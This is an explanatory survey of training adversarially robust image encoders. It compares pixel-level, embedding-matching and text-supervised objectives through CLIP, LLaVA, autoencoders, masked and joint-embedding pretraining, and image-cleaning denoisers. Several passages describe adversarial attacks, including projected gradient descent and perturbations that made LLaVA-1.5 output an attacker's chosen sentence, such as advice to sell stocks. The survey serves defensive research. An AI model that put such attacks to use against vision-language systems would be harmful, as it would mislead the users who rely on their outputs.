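# Pixel-level and semantic objectives in training adversarially robust image encoders

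## Image encoders, adversarial training and the three places to measure error

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Other systems use the embedding to classify the image, caption it or answer questions about it. If the encoder was trained in the ordinary way, an attacker can change the pixels too slightly for a person to notice and still shift the embedding enough to make those systems fail. Adversarial training, the standard defence, trains the network on images altered in this way. However, adversarially trained encoders usually do worse on ordinary images. One explanation is that the drop comes from the training objective, the formula that scores the network's errors during training. Whether this is right depends on what the objective compares.

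### CLIP and the models built on it

Much of the research on robust encoders concerns CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors with the same number of dimensions. Each training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs (32,768 in their runs) and computes the cosine similarity between every image vector and every text vector. It then adjusts both encoders to raise the similarity of the N true pairs and lower that of the N² − N false pairings. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

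Zero-shot classification, meaning classification without training on the task at hand, needs nothing further. To sort photographs into K categories, a user writes a short text for each one, such as "A photo of a dog.", and encodes all K texts. The picture gets the category whose text embedding lies at the smallest angle to the image embedding:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{k=1,\dots,K} \cos(\phi(x), \psi(t_k))$$

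Here φ is the image encoder, ψ the text encoder, x the image and t_k the text for category k. The best CLIP model of Radford and colleagues reached 76.2% accuracy this way on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This matched ResNet-50, an earlier network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples, although CLIP used none of them. CLIP was weak at counting objects, recognising traffic signs and classifying satellite images even without robust training, so a robust encoder's poor score on one of these tasks may not result from that training.

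Vision-language models use the same image encoder to supply input to a language model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a chat language model. A language model represents words as vectors, so LLaVA uses a trained matrix, called the projection, to convert the encoder's output into vectors of the same size. The language model then processes these vectors alongside the words of the question. The first stage of training updates only the projection, using captioned images. The second updates the projection and the language model together, using 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The encoder is frozen in both stages, meaning that its weights don't change. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaces the single matrix with a small network and is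 the version used most often in robustness tests.

Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) used a different method from the same starting point in *OpenFlamingo*. They froze both the CLIP encoder and the language model, then trained a module that condenses the encoder's output and extra layers that pass it to the language model. The frozen encoder remains a reference design. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, presents LLaVA as a minimal template of a frozen encoder, a language model and a shallow projector.

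Freezing makes a robust replacement attractive because an engineer can swap CLIP's encoder for a hardened one and leave everything else unchanged. But it also makes the results easy to misread. The projection and the language model were trained to work with the original encoder's output, so a replacement that retains plenty of information about the picture but arranges it differently will still yield bad captions. These tests therefore measure semantic content as the information that a particular downstream system can use, which may be less than the embedding holds.

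The word "embedding" is also ambiguous. Zero-shot classification uses one vector per image, while LLaVA-1.5 receives 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, one for each patch of the image, according to *X-LLaVA* (2024). Classification and caption scores therefore test different outputs of the same encoder, and one score can change without a matching change in the other.

### Perturbations, budgets and the min-max problem

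An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, chosen to make a model fail. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. Digital images commonly store the red, green and blue of each pixel as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so a budget of 4/255 lets each number rise or fall by at most 4, or about 1.6% of the full range. The attack is strong because it can change every value in the image at once, raising some and lowering others.

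In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) describe perturbations of 2/255 as completely imperceptible and those of 4/255 as noticeable to a user who pays close attention. With perturbations of either size, they could make LLaVA-1.5, running on the original CLIP encoder, output a sentence of their choosing, such as an instruction to sell one's stocks. They tried six target texts on 25 images each and succeeded every time.

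The usual formulation of the defence comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, who wrote adversarial training as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct answer, δ for the perturbation and L for the loss. The condition under "max" keeps every entry of δ within the budget, and 𝔼 averages over the training data. The attacker looks for the permitted perturbation that gives the highest loss (the inner maximum), and the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average (the outer minimum).

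Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network. Projected gradient descent approximates it:

1. Start at the clean image, or at a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, which gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss.
3. Move every pixel value one small, fixed step in its direction.
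4. Pull any value that has left the budget back to the edge (this is the projection), and return to step 2.

After a set number of rounds, training updates the weights on the perturbed image as it would on an ordinary one. Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do significantly better.

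The number of rounds still matters a good deal. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10 in training. When they tested whether a related gradient attack could make LLaVA output chosen sentences, they used 10,000, because the attack was much less successful with 500. A robust score applies only to the attack used to measure it, and a stronger attack can only lower the score.

### Pixels, embeddings and text

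The min-max problem does not specify the loss L. Researchers can choose one that compares images with each other, embeddings with each other, or embeddings with text. We write x for the clean image and z for its perturbed version.

A pixel-level objective compares two images value by value:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \| g(z) - x \|_2^2$$

The network g has to output an image, for example a cleaned-up copy of z. An encoder doesn't output an image, so a pixel-level objective requires either another network that does or a separate cleaning step in front of the encoder.

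An embedding-matching objective compares two embeddings:

$$L_{\text{embedding}} = d\big(\phi(z), \phi_{\text{target}}(x)\big)$$

The distance d can be the squared Euclidean distance, as in FARE, which fine-tunes CLIP to keep its output close to that of the original, frozen encoder. It can also depend only on the angle between embeddings, as in Sim-CLIP, which aligns the embeddings of the clean and perturbed images.

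A text-supervised objective asks whether the perturbed picture still lies nearer to the right text than to the wrong ones:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_y))/\tau)}{\sum_{k} \exp(\cos(\phi(z), \psi(t_k))/\tau)}$$

The text t_y names the correct category, and τ is a scaling constant. TeCoA, the earliest of the three CLIP methods, uses this kind of loss with ImageNet class names.

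Distance in pixels and distance in embeddings can differ greatly, and adversarial images are the clearest case. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of at most 4/255 per value cannot produce a mean squared difference above (4/255)², or about 0.00025. The clean and perturbed images are therefore almost identical in pixel terms, yet the original encoder's outputs for them differ enough to replace a description of a train with financial advice. Conversely, shifting a finely textured photograph sideways by a few pixels changes many pixel values but barely affects what the photograph shows.

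### How researchers test for meaning

Zero-shot accuracy, the share of images assigned to the right category, takes the least compute to measure because it needs only the two CLIP encoders. However, it covers only what category names can express.

Captions are usually scored with CIDEr, which measures agreement with a set of human descriptions (*CIDEr*, 2014). It reduces words to their stems and breaks each caption into sequences of one to four words. A sequence gets more weight the more often it occurs in the caption, and less weight the more images in the dataset have it in their descriptions, so "bald eagle" counts for more than "on a". CIDEr then takes the cosine similarity between the weighted sequences of the machine's caption and those of each human caption, and averages the results. The evaluation server for COCO, the most common caption dataset, uses a variant called CIDEr-D that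 is harder to game (*Microsoft COCO Captions*, 2015). Published scores can exceed 100, and LLaVA-1.5 with the original encoder gets 115.5 on COCO in the tests of Schlarmann and colleagues. Because CIDEr counts matching words, an accurate caption in unusual vocabulary scores low.

Question-answering accuracy is stricter about content. Gao and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches one of a set of reference answers. VQAv2 contains general questions about pictures, while TextVQA contains questions about text that appears in them, which a short caption can leave out.

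*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) introduced POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in an image. It consists of yes-or-no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", half about objects that are present and half about objects that are absent. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. The last group is the hardest because a model can guess "fork" from a dining table without detecting one. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) still uses POPE.

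The main POPE score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of present objects that get a "yes"). A model that answers "yes" to everything has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 67. One of the models in the original study did this. A score in the low seventies is therefore only a few points better than always answering "yes".

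### Clean and robust scores

Each of these tests gives a clean score, measured on unaltered images, and a robust score, measured on attacked ones. The two scores differ greatly for the original CLIP encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues measured its zero-shot accuracy, averaged over 13 datasets other than ImageNet, at 73.1% on clean images and 0.0% under attack at 2/255. LLaVA-1.5's caption score on COCO fell from 115.5 to 3.1 under attack at 4/255.

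The clean score is more direct evidence of lost meaning, since no attack affects it. A robust score depends on both how much the encoder could extract from the original image and how much of that the attack destroyed. Two encoders can therefore have the same robust score even if one extracts more and loses more of it under attack. Averaging clean and robust scores would hide this difference. For captioning and question answering, Schlarmann and colleagues also used different samples for the two scores, attacking 500 images per dataset but computing clean scores on all available images.

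The two scores can also move in opposite directions with the same training loss. Schlarmann and colleagues trained FARE encoders at budgets of 2/255 and 4/255. The larger budget lowered average clean accuracy on the 13 datasets from 67.0% to 61.1% and raised accuracy under attack at 4/255 from 20.5% to 32.4%.

### The claim under examination

The claim is that training an encoder for robustness with a squared-distance loss rewards pixel-level similarity, so the encoder keeps low-level detail and loses the semantic content that captioning, question answering and classification depend on.

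Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Sim-CLIP*, make this kind of criticism of FARE, whose loss function compares embeddings. The criticism combines two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that comparing images pixel by pixel favours colours, edges and textures over what the picture shows. The second is that the squared distance between two embeddings has the same bias, even though it does not compare pixels directly. The first claim could be true even if the second is false. The loss function is also not the only possible cause of lower clean accuracy, since the FARE encoders lost about six points when the budget doubled and the loss function stayed the same.

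## Why reconstructing pixels favours low-level features

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. The half that produces the code is an image encoder, so training an autoencoder gives an image encoder without labels or captions. When each half only multiplies its input by a matrix, the best solution can be derived in a few lines of algebra, and this derivation contains most of the argument against pixel losses.

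### The linear autoencoder

Write the image x as a list of pixel values with the dataset's average subtracted. Let the code be a single number, the component of x along some direction w (a vector of length 1). The decoder multiplies that number by w again. The average squared error is then:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\| x - (w^\top x)\,w \|_2^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|_2^2 - \mathbb{E}\,(w^\top x)^2$$

The first term on the right is the total variance of the pixels, which training can't change. The second is the variance along w. The error is therefore lowest when w points in the direction of greatest variance, and a code with K numbers keeps the K directions of greatest variance. This is principal component analysis (PCA), a method for summarising data that doesn't use labels.

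Plaut (2018), in *From Principal Subspaces to Principal Components with Linear Autoencoders*, treats the link between linear autoencoders and PCA as well known. Kunin (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, adds that training without regularization finds the space spanned by the top principal directions but not the individual directions. This doesn't matter for a linear classifier, which can use any linear combination of those directions.

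Suppose a set of pictures varies in only two ways, which are independent of each other. The first is overall brightness, which has a variance of 9. The second is a pattern that takes the value +1 in every picture of a cat and −1 in every picture of a dog, with equal numbers of each, so its variance is 1. The encoder can use only one number to represent each picture.

- If the code keeps brightness, the error is 1 and the code explains 90% of the variance. A classifier that uses it is right half the time, which is chance.
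- If the code keeps the cat-dog pattern, the error is 9. A classifier that uses it is always right.

If w makes an angle θ with the brightness direction, the error is 1 + 8 sin²θ, so turning w even partly towards the useful pattern increases the error.

However, this result depends on the length of the code and the variance of each direction. A second unit in the code would keep both directions and bring the error to zero. If the cat-dog pattern took the values +4 and −4, its variance would be 16 and the same loss would keep it first. Squared pixel error ranks directions by variance, so semantic content is lost only when the useful directions have low variance and the code is too short to include them.

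The example also depends on the factors being independent. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues, 2026) analyses artificial data with two hidden factors that are uncorrelated but statistically dependent. For example, one factor might tend to be positive whenever the other is far from zero. PCA recovers only the factor that has extra variance. An autoencoder with one hidden unit and a suitable nonlinear function recovers both, even though its reconstruction error is higher than the linear autoencoder's. Deep encoders are nonlinear, so the linear calculation can't show what they learn from photographs.

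### Where photographs keep their class information

In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) used real images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 categories and images of 64 × 64 pixels. They calculated the principal directions of the pixels and projected all the training and test images onto either the highest-variance or the lowest-variance directions. They then trained a ResNet9, a small image classifier, on the projected images.

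The top directions, which hold 90% of the pixel variance, gave 45% test accuracy. The bottom directions, which hold only 20%, gave 55%. (The two shares add up to more than 100% because the sets overlap.)

"Uninformative" is a strong word for this result, since guessing among 200 categories would give 0.5% accuracy. The comparison also favours the bottom set because it contains many more directions, as the variance of natural images is concentrated in relatively few. The experiment shows that much of the class information lies where squared pixel error puts little weight, but not that a short code could hold that information.

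The bottom set beat the top set at every level of filtering, except on datasets whose images have no background. Balestriero and LeCun also calculated how well a linear classifier could perform using the code that best reconstructs the images. For images without a background, a code with about 20% as many numbers as the image was nearly sufficient for classification. Reconstruction and classification matched less well on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has similar photographs but 10 categories instead of 100. On TinyImageNet, the match improved only in proportion to the length of the code. Backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution all seem to widen the gap between reconstructing an image and recognising what is in it.

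Two results connect this linear analysis to deep networks. The first is a theorem that, with a sufficiently flexible encoder, the analysis holds at the start of training for any decoder, and throughout training if the decoder is linear. The second comes from projecting deep autoencoders' reconstructions onto the principal directions of the original images at successive stages of training. The networks learned the top directions first and the bottom ones exponentially more slowly, so the features most useful for recognition came last. This would explain why some autoencoders keep getting better at classification long after their reconstructions look good.

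In a further experiment, Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of autoencoders on ten ImageNet categories, identical except that one of each pair also had a classification loss on its code. For the same reconstruction error, on both training and test images, classification accuracy ranged from about 50% to almost 90%. A large enough code can hold both pixel detail and meaning, and adding the classification loss did not visibly worsen reconstruction, but the pixel loss alone did not favour the encoder that classified better.

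### Noise and masks

Denoising autoencoders and image-cleaning defences trained on pixel error both rebuild a clean image from a corrupted one. The corruption changes which features lower the loss, but not every kind of corruption helps.

Balestriero and LeCun proved that Gaussian noise (independent random changes to every pixel) makes no difference in the linear case. If a direction has variance v and the noise adds variance s to every direction, the autoencoder ranks directions by:

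$$\frac{v^2}{v+s}$$

This score always rises with v, so the order of the features is the same at any noise level. In the cat-dog example, noise with a variance of 4 gives brightness a score of 81/13, or about 6.2, and the cat-dog pattern a score of 1/5, so the code, which has room for only one feature, still stores brightness.

Masking hides parts of the image completely. Balestriero and LeCun also derived the best linear solution for masking and calculated its effect on several datasets. For CIFAR-100, masking brought the reconstruction code closer to one suited to classification, especially when the code was short. For a dataset of handwritten Arabic digits, where reconstruction and classification already agreed well, masking did harm unless it removed single pixels. The best patch size also varied between datasets. The benefit of masking therefore depends on the images, whereas the result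 for Gaussian noise holds for linear models in general. Choosing a good mask may require knowing the task in advance.

The masked autoencoder, or MAE, is the best-known method of this kind. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021) introduced it. The image is a grid of patches, and training works as follows:

1. Hide a large share of the patches, typically 75%.
2. Run the encoder on the visible patches only.
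3. Insert placeholders for the hidden patches and run a smaller decoder on the full grid.
4. Compare the decoder's output with the true pixels of the hidden patches, using mean squared error.

A masked autoencoder (MAE) is still trained with a pixel-level loss, but it can't simply copy its input because some patches are hidden. It can't predict fine texture that appears only in a hidden patch, but its encoder can lower the error by representing what the visible and hidden parts have in common, such as the outline of an animal or the layout of a room. Balestriero and LeCun credit masking with raising MAE's ImageNet accuracy from about 50% to 74%.

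How far this closes the gap depends on the test. Linear probing freezes the encoder and trains one linear layer on its output, so it measures what information is already easy to use in the embedding. Fine-tuning updates the encoder's weights on labelled data and can reorganise its features. According to *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, the two scores are largely uncorrelated. In linear probing, a large MAE encoder reached 75.8% on ImageNet, against 77.6% for MoCo v3, which learns by matching the embeddings of altered copies of an image. Balestriero and LeCun report that fine-tuning raises MAE's accuracy by about 14 points, from 70% to 84%. The linear-probing scores are more relevant here because LLaVA's encoder stays frozen, although LLaVA trains much more than a linear layer on top.

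### Predicting embeddings instead of pixels

Joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) also mask part of the input, but they predict embeddings instead of pixels. *Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes the image version, I-JEPA, as three networks. A context encoder processes part of the image, a target encoder produces embeddings for several other blocks, and a predictor estimates those embeddings from the context and each block's position. The loss compares the predicted embeddings with the actual ones. If the target encoder drops the exact grain of a wooden table, the predictor doesn't have to reproduce it.

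This freedom lets both encoders output the same vector for every image, which makes the prediction perfect but the embedding useless. *LeJEPA* (2025) lists the usual safeguards against this collapse and describes them all as fragile or poorly understood. Some methods force the numbers in the embedding to vary independently, others push the embeddings of different images apart, and others block the training signal from reaching the target encoder. Pixel targets avoid the problem because the true pixels are fixed and differ from image to image.

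In *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) worked out when each approach does better by comparing linear versions of both. The reconstruction model rebuilds an image from an altered copy. The joint-embedding model makes the embeddings of two altered copies agree, while requiring the numbers in the embedding to have equal variance and be uncorrelated with each other. They then asked how strongly the alterations must disturb the irrelevant features before a model drops them.

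The cat-dog example shows how large the difference can be. If brightness is treated as irrelevant, each altered copy can add random brightness with variance s and leave the cat-dog pattern unchanged. Reconstruction again ranks directions by v²/(v + s), where s is now zero for the cat-dog pattern. Brightness scores 81/(9 + s) and the pattern scores 1, so the pattern ranks higher only if s is greater than 72, or eight times the natural variance of brightness. Joint embedding ranks directions by v/(v + s), the share of variance that the two copies have in common. The pattern still scores 1, but brightness scores 9/(9 + s), so the pattern ranks higher with any amount of added noise.

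Reconstruction has the advantage when the irrelevant feature is weak. If brightness had a variance of 0.25, reconstruction would keep the cat-dog pattern without any alterations, while joint embedding would still need some to favour the pattern over brightness. Van Assel and colleagues therefore recommend reconstruction where irrelevant features are weak and nobody knows which alterations would suit the data. They recommend joint embedding where irrelevant features are strong, which they consider typical of real images. More data can't make up for badly chosen alterations in either method, though it can in a supervised model.

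Both of these objectives use squared Euclidean distance. The difference comes from the space in which they measure it and from the constraint on the embeddings, which removes the advantage of high-variance directions. Squaring a distance is therefore not enough to make an objective favour low-level detail. (FARE has a different arrangement again, with a frozen encoder as its target, so this theory doesn't apply to it directly.)

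Van Assel and colleagues also tested deep networks, using linear probing on 100 ImageNet categories with random, non-adversarial corruptions such as blur, noise or pixelation. As the corruption went from mildest to most severe, MAE lost 25.1% of its accuracy on average, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, two joint-embedding methods. With Gaussian noise, MAE's accuracy fell from 61.6% to 44.8% and DINO's from 67.6% to 59.0%.

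### The reply from scale and from handwriting

By 2025, many researchers had concluded that embedding targets were better than pixel targets. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents an encoder trained mainly in embedding space, says that such targets produce higher-level features and describes MAE as a good starting point for fine-tuning. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed that conclusion in *In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training*, which presents Pixio, a modified MAE trained on two billion web images.

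With both encoders frozen, Pixio, which has 631 million parameters, was clearly better at estimating depth than DINOv3, which has 841 million. Its error on indoor scenes was 0.268, against 0.320, which is consistent with pixel training suiting low-level tasks. But Pixio also matched DINOv3 at semantic segmentation, a higher-level task that assigns a category such as "wall" or "person" to every pixel. On ADE20K, a standard set of scenes, a linear layer on the frozen encoder scored 50.2 for Pixio, 50.3 for DINOv3 and 35.2 for the original MAE, measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. With a larger trainable network on top, Pixio was slightly ahead, at 53.6 to 52.3.

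Pixio was weaker at classifying whole images. It trailed DINOv3 in linear probing on ImageNet, though the gap narrowed substantially when Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the last block of each encoder. They note that ImageNet pictures make up 10% of DINOv3's training data, while they deliberately added none to Pixio's. This makes it hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from the objective. The two encoders performed roughly equally in another depth test, but Yang and colleagues trained the whole model for it, so that result is weaker evidence about the frozen features.

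Yang and colleagues changed MAE but kept its pixel loss. In the original 32-block encoder, the best features for classification, depth and segmentation appeared as early as block 20. They conjecture that MAE's decoder is too small to model fine detail, so the last encoder blocks do it instead. Deepening the decoder from 8 blocks to 32 raised ImageNet accuracy from 35.3% to 55.8%, with each image classified by its nearest labelled neighbours. Hiding larger areas, which makes it harder to fill a gap by copying from the adjacent patch, also helped a great deal. With training on the same two billion images, the combined changes raised this accuracy from 37.9% to 59.5%. A gain of over 20 points with the same kind of loss suggests that some of MAE's weakness at recognition came from its architecture and masks.

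Which layers of an encoder hold the useful features also affects how to interpret published scores. *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (2025), which studies models that predict images one pixel at a time, tests every layer with a linear probe and reports the best layer's score. A system that uses only the final layer's output may perform worse than that score suggests.

In *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace*, Garrido-Munoz and Calvo-Zaragoza (2026) challenged the premise about variance. They repeated the projection test of Balestriero and LeCun on lines of handwriting from six collections in five languages. A recogniser trained on the highest-variance directions came close to its performance on full images, while one trained on the lowest-variance directions got nearly every character wrong. This is because the strongest pixel variation on a page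 of writing is between ink and paper, and the shape of the ink identifies the characters.

Six encoders of the same size were trained on the same handwriting and frozen, and a small recurrent network was then fitted to read out the text. MAE had the lowest average character error rate, at 5.5%. SimMIM, another pixel-based method, had 8.7%. The two JEPA methods had 10.6% and 14.7%, and MoCo v3 had 19.2%. SigLIP, which learns from matching images and texts much as CLIP does, had 14.5%, although it was the only one of the six trained with the transcriptions.

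Vision-language models have to read text in images, which TextVQA tests directly. For that task, pixel detail can be semantic content. However, the handwriting result may not apply to images of street signs and shop fronts, where most of the variance comes from the rest of the scene.

### Attacks on encoders trained to reconstruct

All of the evidence so far concerns ordinary, non-adversarial training. It shows which features a pixel loss favours, but not whether those features survive adversarial perturbations or how adversarial training affects them.

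In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) measured the robustness of encoders of the same size but with different pretraining. They fine-tuned each on ImageNet in the ordinary way for 100 epochs (passes through the data), then attacked it with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. BEiT and PeCo hide patches as MAE does, but predict which entry in a learned catalogue of visual patterns matches each hidden patch.

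| Pretraining | Target | Clean accuracy (%) | Under attack, ε = 0.5/255 (%) | Under attack, ε = 1/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | Pixels | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.9 |
| BEiT | Catalogue entries | 83.2 | 25.0 | 6.9 |
| PeCo | Catalogue entries | 84.5 | 31.2 | 13.1 |
| MoCo v3 | Embeddings | 83.1 | 32.1 | 11.9 |
| Supervised | Labels | 81.8 | 26.2 | 8.8 |

MAE had by far the lowest robust accuracy, although its clean accuracy was among the highest. But none of these encoders is robust in any useful sense, since all five scored 0.4% or less under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of attacks, at a perturbation budget of 1/255. The table shows how quickly each encoder fails as the budget grows from a very low level.

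Huang and colleagues suggest that predicting raw pixels makes an encoder depend on fine detail, which is also where adversarial perturbations tend to lie. When they filtered fine detail out of the test images, MAE lost more accuracy than BEiT and PeCo. This fits their explanation, though those two models differ from MAE in more than the prediction target. For a cleaner comparison, they added a second term to MAE's loss that compared the rebuilt and original images through the features of a small pretrained network. Accuracy under attack at 1/255 rose from 1.9% to 9.3%, and clean accuracy rose slightly, to 83.9%.

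A pixel loss can also be used inside the min-max problem. In one experiment, an attacker perturbed the visible patches during pretraining to maximise the reconstruction error on the hidden ones, while the model learned to rebuild the clean pixels. After fine-tuning, accuracy under projected gradient descent at 1/255 was 8.4%, but AutoAttack still reduced it to zero. Clean accuracy on ImageNet was 83.7%, almost the same as without the attacker, but it fell from 72.4% to 70.4% on a texture dataset and from 81.8% to 78.0% on a bird species dataset. Fine-tuning on labelled images can restore class information that pretraining neglected, so these clean scores don't measure how useful the frozen encoder would have been to a captioning system.

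## Pixel loss against feature loss in defences that clean the image

An engineer can protect a classifier without retraining it by placing a second network in front of it to clean each image. The cleaning network can learn to match either the clean image's pixels or the classifier's response to the clean image, while everything else stays the same, which allows a direct test of the two kinds of loss. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) made this comparison on ImageNet in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*.

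### One denoiser, two losses

The classifier f was Inception v3, an existing ImageNet model whose weights stayed fixed. The denoiser D takes an adversarial image z and outputs a cleaned image x̂ = D(z). The pixel-guided denoiser minimises the difference between this image and the clean original x:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \| \hat{x} - x \|_1$$

The high-level representation guided denoiser minimises the difference between the classifier's responses to the two images:

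$$L_{\text{feature}} = \| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \|_1$$

Here f_l is the output of layer l of the classifier, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute differences. In the feature-guided version, l is the last convolutional layer, which supplies the features for the final classification. In the logit-guided version, l is the layer of raw class scores (logits). Neither version needs labels, but Liao and colleagues also trained a version that uses true labels and the classifier's ordinary loss.

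Neither formula squares the differences, so the comparison tests only where to measure the error. The feature-guided loss is an embedding-matching objective, but it trains the denoiser and leaves the encoder unchanged.

Liao and colleagues took 30 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and attacked each of these 30,000 images in seven ways to make 210,000 adversarial training images. The attacks took between one and eight gradient steps against Inception v3, two other classifiers or all three together, with budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. They generated all these images in advance, whereas the attacker in the min-max problem responds to the network as it learns.

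The denoiser was a U-net, an autoencoder with extra connections that let fine detail bypass the compressed code. It estimated the perturbation and subtracted it from the image. For comparison, Liao and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder with the pixel loss.

### How a small pixel error grows

On images attacked at 4/255, the pixel-trained U-net had a lower average pixel error than the pixel-trained plain autoencoder (0.0140 against 0.0359), but, surprisingly, Inception v3 classified far fewer of its outputs correctly (20.0% against 51.4%). Without any defence, the pixel error was 0.0177 and the accuracy 14.5%. The autoencoder's images were therefore about twice as far from the originals as the untreated adversarial images, but much easier to classify. Its narrow code probably removed much of the perturbation along with the fine detail. However, the autoencoder also reduced accuracy on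 clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%, while the U-net reduced it only to 75.3%.

These two networks have different architectures, but the U-net's scores alone support the same conclusion. On clean images, it introduced a pixel error of 0.0150 and accuracy was 75.3%. On attacked images, it left a slightly smaller error, 0.0140, but accuracy was 20.0%. The direction of the error can explain this difference in accuracy, but its size can't.

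Suppose a unit in the classifier adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. Random changes of 4/255 to each pixel mostly cancel out and typically shift the sum by about 0.016. An attacker who gives each change the same sign as the pixel's weight shifts the sum by 1.57, a hundred times as much. If a denoiser removes 80% of that perturbation, the rest still shifts the sum by 0.31, about 20 times the effect of the random noise.

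Liao and colleagues call the growth of such a residue through the network error amplification. They measured it at each layer as the relative change in the classifier's response:

$$E_l = \frac{\| f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x) \|_1}{\| f_l(x) \|_1}$$

They averaged this over 30 images attacked at 16/255. The pixel-guided denoiser greatly reduced the error at the input, but the remaining error grew from layer to layer. At the top layer it was almost as large as for untreated adversarial images and far larger than for images with random noise. With the logit-guided denoiser, the error at the top layer was close to that for images with random noise.

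The accuracies followed the same pattern. All the denoisers in this table are U-nets. The model without a denoiser is an Inception v3 that had ensemble adversarial training, which uses adversarial images made from several models.

| Defence | Clean (%) | Attack on Inception v3, 4/255 (%) | Same, 16/255 (%) | Attack on Inception v4, 4/255 (%) | Same, 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
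| Pixel-guided | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Feature-guided | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Logit-guided | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
| Label-guided | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |

Replacing the pixel loss with the feature loss raised accuracy on perturbations of size 4/255 from 20.0% to 73.7%, and also slightly raised clean accuracy. The gap between the two losses was much smaller for attacks computed on Inception v4, a model that Liao and colleagues had kept out of training. Those perturbations match the weights of Inception v3 less closely, so any perturbation left after cleaning does less harm.

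The logit-guided denoiser's output had more pixel noise than the adversarial image it started from, because the denoiser overcorrected the perturbation and added changes of its own that helped the classifier. These changes also helped with a different classifier and with categories not used in training. A denoiser trained with Inception v3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet at 4/255 from 63.3% to 75.8%. Another, trained on 750 categories, raised accuracy on the remaining 250 from 15.4% to 73.9%.

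### Attacks that take the denoiser into account

A feature-guided defence from the same team finished first among 107 teams in a competition that Google Brain ran in 2017. Every defence faced the attacks submitted by all the teams, as Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. They add that defences based on denoising can work against an attacker who doesn't know about them but fail against one who does.

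Liao and colleagues described the attacks on Inception v3 as "white-box", a term for attacks made with full knowledge of the system. However, they computed those attacks on the classifier alone, without the denoiser. They concede in a footnote that "oblivious attacks" would be the more accurate name.

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked the denoiser and classifier together. Projected gradient descent, with perturbations of up to 4/255, reduced accuracy to 0%. They needed no special technique because the gradient passes through the denoiser as it does through any other network. When they chose a wrong label in advance, the attack produced that label every time. They argue that security against oblivious attacks, which don't account for the defence, has little practical value because any serious attacker would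 consider that a defence might be in place.

The comparison of losses still holds for the images Liao and colleagues tested. Pixel error was a poor guide to whether the classifier would succeed, while matching the classifier's features worked far better and barely reduced clean accuracy. But this isn't evidence that a feature loss makes a system robust, since an attack defeated the denoiser with only a quarter of the largest perturbation budget in its training set. The results also don't show which loss would do better against an informed attacker, because Athalye and Carlini didn't test the pixel-guided version.

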